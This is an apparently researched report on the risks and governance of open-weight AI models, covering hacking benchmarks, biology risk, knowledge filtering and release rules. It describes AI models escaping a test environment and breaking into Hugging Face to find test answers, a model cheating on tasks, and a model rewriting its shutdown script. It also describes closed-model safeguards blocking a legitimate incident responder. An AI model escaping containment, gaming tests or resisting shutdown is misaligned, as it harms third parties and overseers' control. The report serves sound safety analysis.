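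Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. On ExploitBench, according to Securities Times's account of their report, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find an unknown flaw in a web browser, and confirmed in an isolated environment that an attack exploiting the flaw worked.

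So an open model matched April's Mythos Preview within about five months, at least on this test. It probably did not match September's best closed models. The closed models that CAISI and AISI used in July succeeded on nearly half the tasks, far more often than Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's test, either because they were better or because the two tests counted success differently. Epoch AI's longer estimate of the lag, 6 to 7 months, also suggests that this one benchmark slightly overstates GLM-5.3's ability.

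Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against the safeguarded Claude models they tried. Anthropic sells a competing product, but others have also raised concerns. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks and broke some of its instructions.

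The failure rate matters mostly for casual misuse. Even if GLM-5.3 refused every dangerous request at release, a determined attacker could alter the weights to remove the refusals. Stronger refusals would stop the much larger number of people who lack the skill or patience to do that.

In August, before Anthropic's report, Z.ai argued that the model would work as an "open shield" for defenders, but admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It held the weights back for about two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai also promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to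 verified users. Unless it removed those functions from the published weights, it can enforce that limit only on its own service.

By mid-September, Z.ai said that 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products and work. Hackers on Russian-language forums have also discussed how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August, Axios also mentioned a reported attack on Taiwan's government by people using open-source agents. To measure marginal risk, we would need to estimate how many successful attacks would have failed without open models, and we can't do that from either report.

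### Attacks that start from a published fix

The clearest measurement of what an open model adds comes from an experiment with the Firefox browser. Mozilla develops Firefox's code in public, so anyone can read a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, and the fix gives a strong hint about the flaw. Security specialists call the time between the fix's publication and the update's arrival the patch gap. To exploit it, attackers used to need either a lot of time and expertise or access to a restricted closed model.

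*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between September 17 and October 26. Epoch AI asked it to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the quickest took 12 hours. Neither the hosting companies' safeguards nor Z.ai's stopped it.

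The $1,000 leaves out the cost of learning how to do it. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that too, though people who had already done the work could repeat it cheaply or sell it to others. Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser and failed. Ament and colleagues are not much reassured by that failure, because a better open model or better instructions might succeed.

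Closed models can do similar work. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that its public models could build some too with their safeguards off. This success rate is not comparable with Epoch AI's, which counts browser versions. One version can contain several fixes, and an attacker needs a working attack from only one of them. But Anthropic's result suggests that safeguards are the main barrier to a member of the public doing this with Claude. An equally skilled model without effective safeguards therefore poses a real marginal risk, at least until defenders adapt.

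Browser makers can adapt quickly. GLM-5.3's attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in its October 27 version after Epoch AI reported it. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, and Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to send them to users. The owners of a hospital scanner or a factory controller, who may wait months or years for an update, would find it much harder to adapt. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

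### The break-in at Hugging Face

Defenders can download the same models, and one did so with some success in July 2026. An AI agent broke into the internal systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the week of July 13. It accessed some internal datasets and stole cloud and other credentials. The company found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

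The security team had to go through a record of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because analysing an attack involves the same malicious commands and code as carrying one out. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Fortune, 2026). The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct what had happened. Running the model locally also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to send the stolen passwords and other secrets in the records to another company. The Stack quotes Hugging Face's advice that other defenders should have a capable model ready to run themselves.

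On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had been taking a test of hacking skill. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they found a previously unknown flaw in software inside OpenAI's test environment and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Keeping a model's weights private therefore does not rule out attacks by that model.

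The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, but weaker evidence that defenders need open models. A closed developer could approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, and this was already happening on a small scale. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Early access gave them a head start, which an open release cannot do because attackers get the model on the same day. But a small company outside the program gets no head start, and it may not learn that it needs approval until someone has broken in.

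Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated and points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because Delangue's argument fits software that one company updates for everyone, such as a browser, while Papadatos's fits organisations that have to protect many old systems with few staff.

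Open models also make defence less dependent on any one supplier. If every security team used the same closed service, an outage, a change in its rules or a government order could cut them all off at once, while a team with its own copy of a model could keep working.

### Why biology may be different

A software company can write a fix in a day and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. A vaccine takes longer to reach people because it needs trials, and each dose has to be manufactured and injected. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. The trials then took most of the year, and it was late 2021 before half of the world's people had received a first dose of any vaccine.

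In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take several years even if everything went well. He rejects the claim in the industry's open letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

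The argument depends on the attack being quick. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skills, equipment and materials as well as information, and much of the skill comes from practice. Governments and companies can also defend against several threats at once by controlling the supply of materials, for example by checking who orders synthetic DNA. These defences work whichever model the attacker uses. But an attacker with a contagious virus may need to succeed only once, so even a small increase in the chance of success could matter more than a large increase in ordinary computer crime.

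Tests of knowledge give worrying results. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 44% of difficult questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now do better than people with PhDs on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. These results are mainly for closed models, but open models have usually caught up within months.

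Practical tests have been less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with language models and the internet and the others with only the internet. The models made no detectable difference to how many people completed the central series of tasks (about 5% with models and 7% without), though people with a model did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial measures marginal risk properly because it compares people who have AI with similar people who have only the internet. But so few people finished that it could have missed a modest benefit, and the best models anyone can download today are more capable than the ones these beginners used.

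OpenAI assessed marginal risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could, on the assumption that somebody else would try after the release. OpenAI trained the model further on difficult biology problems and let it search the internet. The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. It did slightly better in biology than existing open models. OpenAI concluded that the release would not add much risk. It was judging its own product, but few other developers have tested how dangerous a hostile user could make their models.

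Results for later models are less reassuring. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that Moonshot's open model had dual-use abilities, which can serve good or harmful ends, similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. K2.5 refused far fewer requests connected with chemical, biological and other weapons. The closed models are not known to have caused a biological attack, so similar abilities do not prove that K2.5 is dangerous. But they do mean that a model of similar quality is now available without the protections around the closed ones.

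Besides chatbots, open models include specialised programs that scientists use to predict the structure of proteins or write genetic sequences. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 of the best of these tools in 2025 and put 13 in their highest category of possible misuse. Eight of the 13 were fully open. Biologists share such tools because other scientists need them, so restrictions would also slow research on vaccines and treatments.

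### Studying a model from the inside

Experiments on a model's internals also help AI safety researchers, and AISI relies on open weights for some of its work on model transparency.

Access to model weights has helped researchers investigate emergent misalignment. In February 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained to write insecure computer code without warning the user also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving people. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, which the researchers could train further through OpenAI's service but whose internals they could not inspect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then reproduced the problem in open models as small as half a billion weights and found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad behaviour. Suppressing this pattern largely stopped the behaviour,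 even in models that had learned it from different examples.

OpenAI found related patterns inside its own models, so this research can be done without public weights. Public weights let people who do not work for the developer do the research too, and publish the results whether or not the developer likes them. Closed developers could give trusted outsiders similar access, but the developers would choose who gets it.

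The main doubt is whether results from small open models apply to the most capable closed ones, which could behave in ways no small model does. This doubt weakens as open models approach the frontier, but their possible misuse also becomes more serious. Amodei does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Some researchers are trying to produce models that remain safe after people have the weights. Their approach is to remove dangerous knowledge during training, rather than train the model to withhold it, because a model cannot output information it never learned.

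The simplest way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to filter its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first searched the data for terms related to biological threats. They then used a small model to classify the documents containing those terms, so that they could remove the dangerous ones and keep the harmless ones. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on all of it, and compared them.

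Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training.

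A rich attacker might still restore the knowledge by trying harder, since the attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, which used about 550 billion tokens. The filtered models could also use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search engine, so filtering offers less protection against someone who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them.

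Other attempts at filtering have removed less. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a filter reduced a model's score on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the filter cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on harmless subjects hardly changed. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, which made the model poor at predicting such viruses. Other researchers later restored part of this ability with modest further training.

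A filter can also miss some dangerous documents. The whole model can then learn from them, and larger models need fewer examples to learn a subject. Modular training tries to confine the dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. Amodei cites recent work on this method by Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also does safety research, as a promising way to make open models safer.

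Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the idea in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In ordinary training, each passage of text can change every weight. Their method works differently:

1. The developer reserves a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject.
2. When a passage is labelled as belonging to that subject, training changes only the reserved weights.
3. When a passage is labelled as harmless, the model has to manage with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns not to depend on them.
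4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero and publishes the rest.

Passages with no label can change any of the weights. If some are about the unwanted subject, most of what they teach still ends up in the reserved part, because that part already deals with the subject. With filtering, whatever the model learns from a missed passage stays in the published model. The developer could also keep the complete model for approved laboratories and publish a version without the reserved part, without paying for two training runs.

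Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, the method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. The model learned everything else about 5% less efficiently. Restoring the biology took seven times as many further training steps as it did after a common method of making a finished model forget. But the model had about 254 million weights, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Kimi K3, and the researchers removed ordinary biology rather than knowledge of weapons. Like filtering, the method does not stop a user from supplying the missing information to the model.

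Both methods suit biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good programming assistant, although a virologist would find it less useful. Leaving out knowledge of how software fails would weaken the assistant much more, because programmers need that knowledge to find and fix their own mistakes.

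## Rules for deciding what to release and when

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model still has to decide whether and when to publish the weights. The usual argument for waiting is that it slows attackers and gives defenders time to prepare. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that waiting also slows defenders, and works out when it delays them more than it delays attackers.

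### Four policies and three groups

Commey compares four policies for a finished AI model that people could use for both attack and defence:

- Controlled access: the developer keeps the weights and offers the model through a service that it can monitor and withdraw.
- Defenders first: selected defenders get the model now, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- Open with safeguards: the developer publishes the weights at once, with the usual safeguards built in.
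- Open with few restrictions: the developer publishes the weights at once, with hardly any safeguards.

These policies affect three groups differently. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a way around a restriction. They might steal the weights, distil the hosted service, buy access through a middleman or use a similar foreign model. Casual attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include small companies, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, and many of them have no way around a restriction.

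### Who waits longer

Commey assumes that a group without access to the model has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute at any moment. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers, an average wait of about 13 months, and 0.70 for defenders, an average of about 17 months.

Access that comes later is worth less, and the discount rate ρ expresses how much less. Commey sets ρ at 0.35 a year, so access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. A group that gets a substitute after T years and keeps it for ever has access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. The average over all possible waits is

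A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

For skilled attackers, A is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or 2.09 discounted years of access. For defenders, it is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or 1.90. Both groups would have had 1/0.35, or 2.86, if the developer had published the weights immediately. Attackers therefore lose 0.77 discounted years when the weights are withheld, and defenders lose 0.95, about 24% more. A different discount rate would change these numbers, but defenders lose more whenever they are slower than attackers to find a substitute.

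Nobody has measured the two rates. Commey also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently of each other. But a common substitute is another company's open-weight model, which attackers and defenders can download on the same day. If most substitutes were of this kind, the two groups would lose similar amounts of time. Attackers with money would still have some advantage. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which a state agency can get more easily than a small hospital can.

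### Why a longer wait for defenders does not settle the matter

At these rates, a skilled attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, so publishing the weights raises the chance of having such a model by then by 39 percentage points. It raises a defender's chance by 50 points. But casual attackers have almost no other way to get a comparable model, so it raises their chance by close to 100 points. Publication could help defenders more than it helps skilled attackers and still do more harm than good, because it would create many new casual attackers.

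The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders. Publication then adds slightly more to the attackers' expected ability after a year than to the defenders' (0.68 units against 0.61).

If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding a model does nothing to slow that state. The decision then depends only on whether keeping the model from casual attackers would prevent more harm than denying defenders access would cause.

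Commey ranks the four policies by combining these effects with the benefits of wider access, such as privacy and competition, and a one-time penalty for publishing something that nobody can withdraw. The table gives each policy's score at the paper's starting values, where higher is better, and the share of 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs in which that policy comes first.

| Policy | Score | Share of combinations it wins | When it does best |
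|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% | Casual misuse is severe and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes |
| Defenders first | −1.07 | 31% | Casual misuse is fairly high, but wide access for defenders is valuable |
| Open with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | Casual misuse is moderate |
| Open with few restrictions | −1.96 | 7% | Casual misuse is very low |

Safeguards help in most of these cases, even though skilled attackers can remove them. Commey starts by assuming that safeguards prevent 62% of casual misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%. When there is hardly any casual misuse to prevent, the loss to defenders is larger than the benefit, so it is better to leave the safeguards out.

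The shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access won 32% of combinations when Commey widened the ranges and 8% when they were narrower. Comparisons within the original ranges are more informative. Controlled access won only 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of casual misuse, but 38% in the highest. Its share changed less with the speed of skilled attackers, from 25% when they were slowest to 13% when they were fastest. So even if we knew exactly who would be delayed by withholding a model, we would still need to know how many people would misuse it only because it was easy to get.

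### How long a head start lasts

Early access protects people only if the selected defenders finish using it before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Finding a flaw is not enough, because someone also has to fix it, test the fix and install it. If defenders finish this work at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they finish in time is

[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)],

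where λ is again the skilled attackers' rate. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, which means that defenders need about five months on average. With attackers at 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time, a three-month one 42% and a two-week one 9%. If defenders needed two years on average and attackers only three months, even an unlimited head start would succeed just 11% of the time.

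With the starting values, the best head start is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. A head start that long would also be hard to maintain. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, another company will probably publish a similar model long before it ends.

Commey suggests tying the public release to what defenders have achieved, such as tested fixes and protected systems, instead of setting a date in advance. Governments can help defenders work faster. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks reports of flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to act. The White House did not say in its announcement how quickly anyone was fixing the flaws.

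### Why a company's choice may differ from the public's

A company weighs its own profit against only the part of the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose a release would earn the company $50 million, bring other people $30 million in benefits and cause $100 million in harm. If the company expects to pay for a tenth of the harm, it gains $40 million from the release, while society loses $20 million overall. Commey expects companies to release too much when they give models away to undercut a rival or set a standard and other people suffer from the misuse.

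If a company does not profit from the security work that outsiders would do with a model's weights, it may also withhold a model that the public would be better off having. Keeping the model closed protects the company's subscription income and its control over customers, whether or not doing so makes anyone safer. So a company's preference for releasing or withholding a model is poor evidence of what is best.

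### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published rules for such decisions on December 3, 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) calls the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* China's first policy of its kind written specifically for open weights. DeepSeek repeats in the summary that it intends to keep publishing weights. But it will now approve hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so a model may be available on its website but never for download.

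DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without permission. In each area it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models that the public can use, and the result determines the tier.

| Tier | The model's level in that area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
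|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the standard checks |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | After further analysis, protective measures and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Only if a documented safety margin separates the remaining risk from DeepSeek's "red lines" |

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists the conditions for L2 in more detail. DeepSeek must prioritize protections that still work after publication. It must test the model without the filters that surround its hosted service, and consider releasing it in stages. Its ethics committee must also explicitly approve the release.

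Removing the filters can greatly change how a model behaves. In November, at DeepSeek's request, the safety consultancy Concordia AI tested a version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. One test checked whether the model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews reports that it did so 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. If DeepSeek had tested only the hosted service, with its filters, it would have underestimated how often the published model does this.

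*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek has also separated the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases. But the committee's regular members all work for DeepSeek, and 刘 doubts that companies will keep promises of this kind when they conflict with business interests. DeepSeek will publish a statement with each model that lists the risks it assessed and its reasons for the release. Outsiders will still have difficulty checking whether it keeps its promises, because it uses expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of a model's safety margin.

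Unlike a single ranking, DeepSeek's tiers would identify a model that is mediocre overall but the most dangerous one available in biology. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would have been at least L2 on release, because the American testing centre CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Comparing a model with its rivals measures danger less well, because the model's tier can fall without the model becoming any safer. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model slightly better at hacking than any open-weight model, which makes it L2. If a less careful company then publishes a better one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1. This follows the logic of marginal risk, but it lets the least cautious developer lower everyone's standards. DeepSeek's procedure may limit this effect, because according to 程 it records how much a release adds to the accumulated risk as well as how much it adds by itself. The committee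 will use its judgement to decide how much weight to give the accumulated risk.

DeepSeek compares what models can do, but Commey's analysis suggests that the hardware they need also matters. Two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if one runs on a laptop and the other needs 64 chips, because casual attackers are much more likely to use the laptop model.

### Releasing a model in stages

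In July 2026, Thinking Machines, the start-up that released Inkling, set out a more gradual approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company says it will choose the most open option that the evidence supports and widen access as it learns more. It might start with a monitored service or give the model to vetted defenders. It could also let customers train the model further on the company's machines, so they could adapt it without holding the weights. This last option is close to the company's main business, so it would benefit commercially from a long intermediate stage.

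Releasing a model in stages is useful because the developer can reverse every step except the last. Suppose there is a 5% chance that three more months of monitored use would reveal a problem, that the problem would do $400 million of damage if the weights were public, and that the delay would cost users $10 million. Waiting avoids an expected loss of $20 million and costs half as much, so the developer should wait, even though the model is probably harmless.

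DeepSeek's tiers depend mainly on the new model and its rivals, while Thinking Machines also considers whether the rest of society is ready. A model too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable once organisations have fixed the flaws it can find. Thinking Machines' approach is closer to what Commey recommends, but readiness is harder to measure than a test score, and the company has not set how ready society must be before a release. Commey recommends that developers review their decisions whenever a new foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply, someone removes a model's safeguards or defenders fail to install promised fixes.

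Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, including harmful requests in 17 languages, and gave four outside organisations early access to test the model. Two of them looked at weapons, hacking, and scheming or sabotage by the model itself. The company also trained the model further to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It didn't think matching those models on dangerous skills was enough to justify publishing, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make those skills easier to use.

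Inkling was not a leading model, so this was a fairly easy case. Either company's rules will face a harder test when its best model fails the comparison and a competitor is about to publish something similar.

### What the United States has decided

The American government had not banned Chinese open models by early December 2026, although officials discussed a ban in July. It has mostly limited what public employees may use. In January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and Texas banned the company's app from government devices. In June 2025 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill that would bar federal agencies, with some exceptions, from using AI made by companies in China and several other countries.

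Rules like these leave private users free to choose. A ban on an app also does not affect the model's weights, which an American company can run on American machines. Some federal policy favours downloadable models. Commey describes a June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security that requires agencies to prevent suppliers or adversaries from unilaterally switching off or altering important systems. An agency with its own copy of a model can meet that requirement more easily than one that depends on a hosted service. The memorandum also lets agencies adapt open-source systems when ordinary commercial access does not suit their work.

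There are several proposals for testing models before release. Dario Amodei's would cover all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. OpenAI told the Senate in 2023 that it supported outside testing and a licensing or registration system for the most capable models, and warned that the rules would need international coordination to work. In draft guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the government, asks developers to consider marginal risk. But the White House's current framework for AI developers is voluntary and does not cover open models.

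A compulsory test could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but not a company in China or France. The government could still forbid American cloud companies to host models that had failed the test or had not been tested.

### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government has promoted open models for practical reasons. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say open release helps make up for a shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. In August they thought the government was moving towards three levels of control. Developers would be free to publish basic models, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

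The export rules that two ministries proposed on October 16 have a similar structure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict the export of another 26. The banned technologies include the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or central government functions. Few companies would have published such models even without the ban.

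The restricted list matters more for open models, because it could cover the largest and most capable ones. Webster notes that observers have been predicting since January 2025 that the government would eventually force Chinese AI to become more closed. The draft can be read as the start of that. But analysts quoted in Global Times say that companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules, and officials and experts told China Daily that China remained committed to openness (*Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026).

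Whether companies could keep releasing open models depends largely on how officials would treat a public download. An export licence normally covers a particular buyer and purpose, but a company that posts weights online does not know who will download them. If each release needed one general approval, companies could continue to publish open models with some delay. If they had to identify every recipient, they could not publish restricted models openly. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16, and the quick registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that officials intended to approve at least some models.

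The draft's size limit of 2 trillion weights would also be a crude way to identify dangerous models, because small models such as Olmo can match much larger ones on some tests. The separate restriction on world-leading abilities might cover a small, dangerous model, but someone would have to decide which abilities count and how to test them.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements, but a developer that makes money from the model loses the exemption (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*). The definition of making money is important because many companies that give weights away also sell a hosted version.

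The exemption has other limits. Developers of open-source models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption also does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with a little over half that amount, so a successor trained with twice as much computing would exceed the threshold. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights.

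Qiu and colleagues study how the definition of "open source" affects what companies release. In their model, a developer chooses a level of openness between 0 and 1, and another company then adapts the AI model for a particular use. If the developer's openness is below a threshold θ, it has to bear the cost of regulation, p. It meets the threshold only if p is at least

θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁).

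Here α₀ is the performance of the original model and α₁ is its performance after the other company has improved it. For simplicity, the formula sets revenue equal to final performance. The first term, δα₁, is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model. The second is the cost of documenting and releasing the model. The formula then subtracts two benefits of release: the developer's gain in reputation, εα₁, and what it saves by not running the model for users, cα₁.

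Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the companies would share revenue equally, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and the adaptation adds almost nothing. The developer would then open a model with performance 1 only if the cost of regulation were at least 0.67, and a model with performance 5 only if it were at least 3.35. An exemption from paperwork might therefore lead the developer of a modest model to meet the definition, while the developer of a leading model does the paperwork and stays closed.

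A strict definition of openness can backfire. If the threshold is too high relative to the cost of regulation, the developer keeps its model closed and pays that cost. The developer and the company that adapts the model are then both worse off, and nobody gets a more open model. If the threshold and the cost are both extremely high, the developer withdraws from the market. Qiu and colleagues find that regulation can leave both companies better off when the original model is weak, because the improvements make up for the lost revenue. When the original model is strong, openness mostly moves money from the developer to the company that adapts it.

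In much of the model, a developer that complies does only what the threshold requires. If a definition asks only for weights and a permissive licence, many companies will presumably publish those and keep their data and code private. Requiring everything needed to repeat the training would serve researchers better, but fewer companies would comply. Qiu and colleagues leave out safety and competition between developers, so they cannot say how strict the definition should be.

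### What nobody can enforce afterwards

All of these rules work best before a model is published. American chip controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China requires public AI services at home to pass security assessments, but as Commey notes, this does not give officials the power to recall copies held abroad. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and the developer can delete its own files, but copies held by other people will remain.

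Licences don't help much either. According to 程, DeepSeek says its licences and terms of use cover the harms in its policy. But it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use a model for any purpose. Enforcing even a strict licence requires finding the person who broke it and taking them to court, which is rarely possible with an anonymous criminal or a foreign army.

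After a model is released, governments can still restrict cloud hosting, punish attacks and control dangerous materials, because none of these measures requires recalling the model. But limits on hosting will become less effective as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models that people can run at home.

### What the rules would do to the supply of open models

Under DeepSeek's policy, most ordinary releases should continue. The tiers depend on a model's dangerous abilities, so DeepSeek could publish an excellent translation model after the standard checks. The policy is more likely to restrict programming assistants, which are among the most valuable releases, because programming skills also help with hacking.

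The strongest models may become available only as hosted services. ChinaTechNews expects that users outside China could have only earlier or less risky versions to run on their own machines. China's draft export rules would encourage companies to host models rather than release them, because the rules exempt hosted services.

As long as closed models keep improving, DeepSeek might hold a model back for only a few months. A model that equals the closed frontier in January is L3, but if closed developers have moved ahead by May, it becomes L2 and the committee can approve it without showing the same safety margin. The wait could be shorter if another developer published a more dangerous open model first, because DeepSeek's model would then drop to L1.

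These rules would become stricter in practice if the closed developers slowed down. 刘 reports that by November 2026 OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. A two-month pause would make little difference, but if a crash stopped the closed developers for years, the level that defines L3 would stop rising. Open developers that caught up would then have to demonstrate a safety margin for every further improvement in a dangerous area, or withhold the weights.
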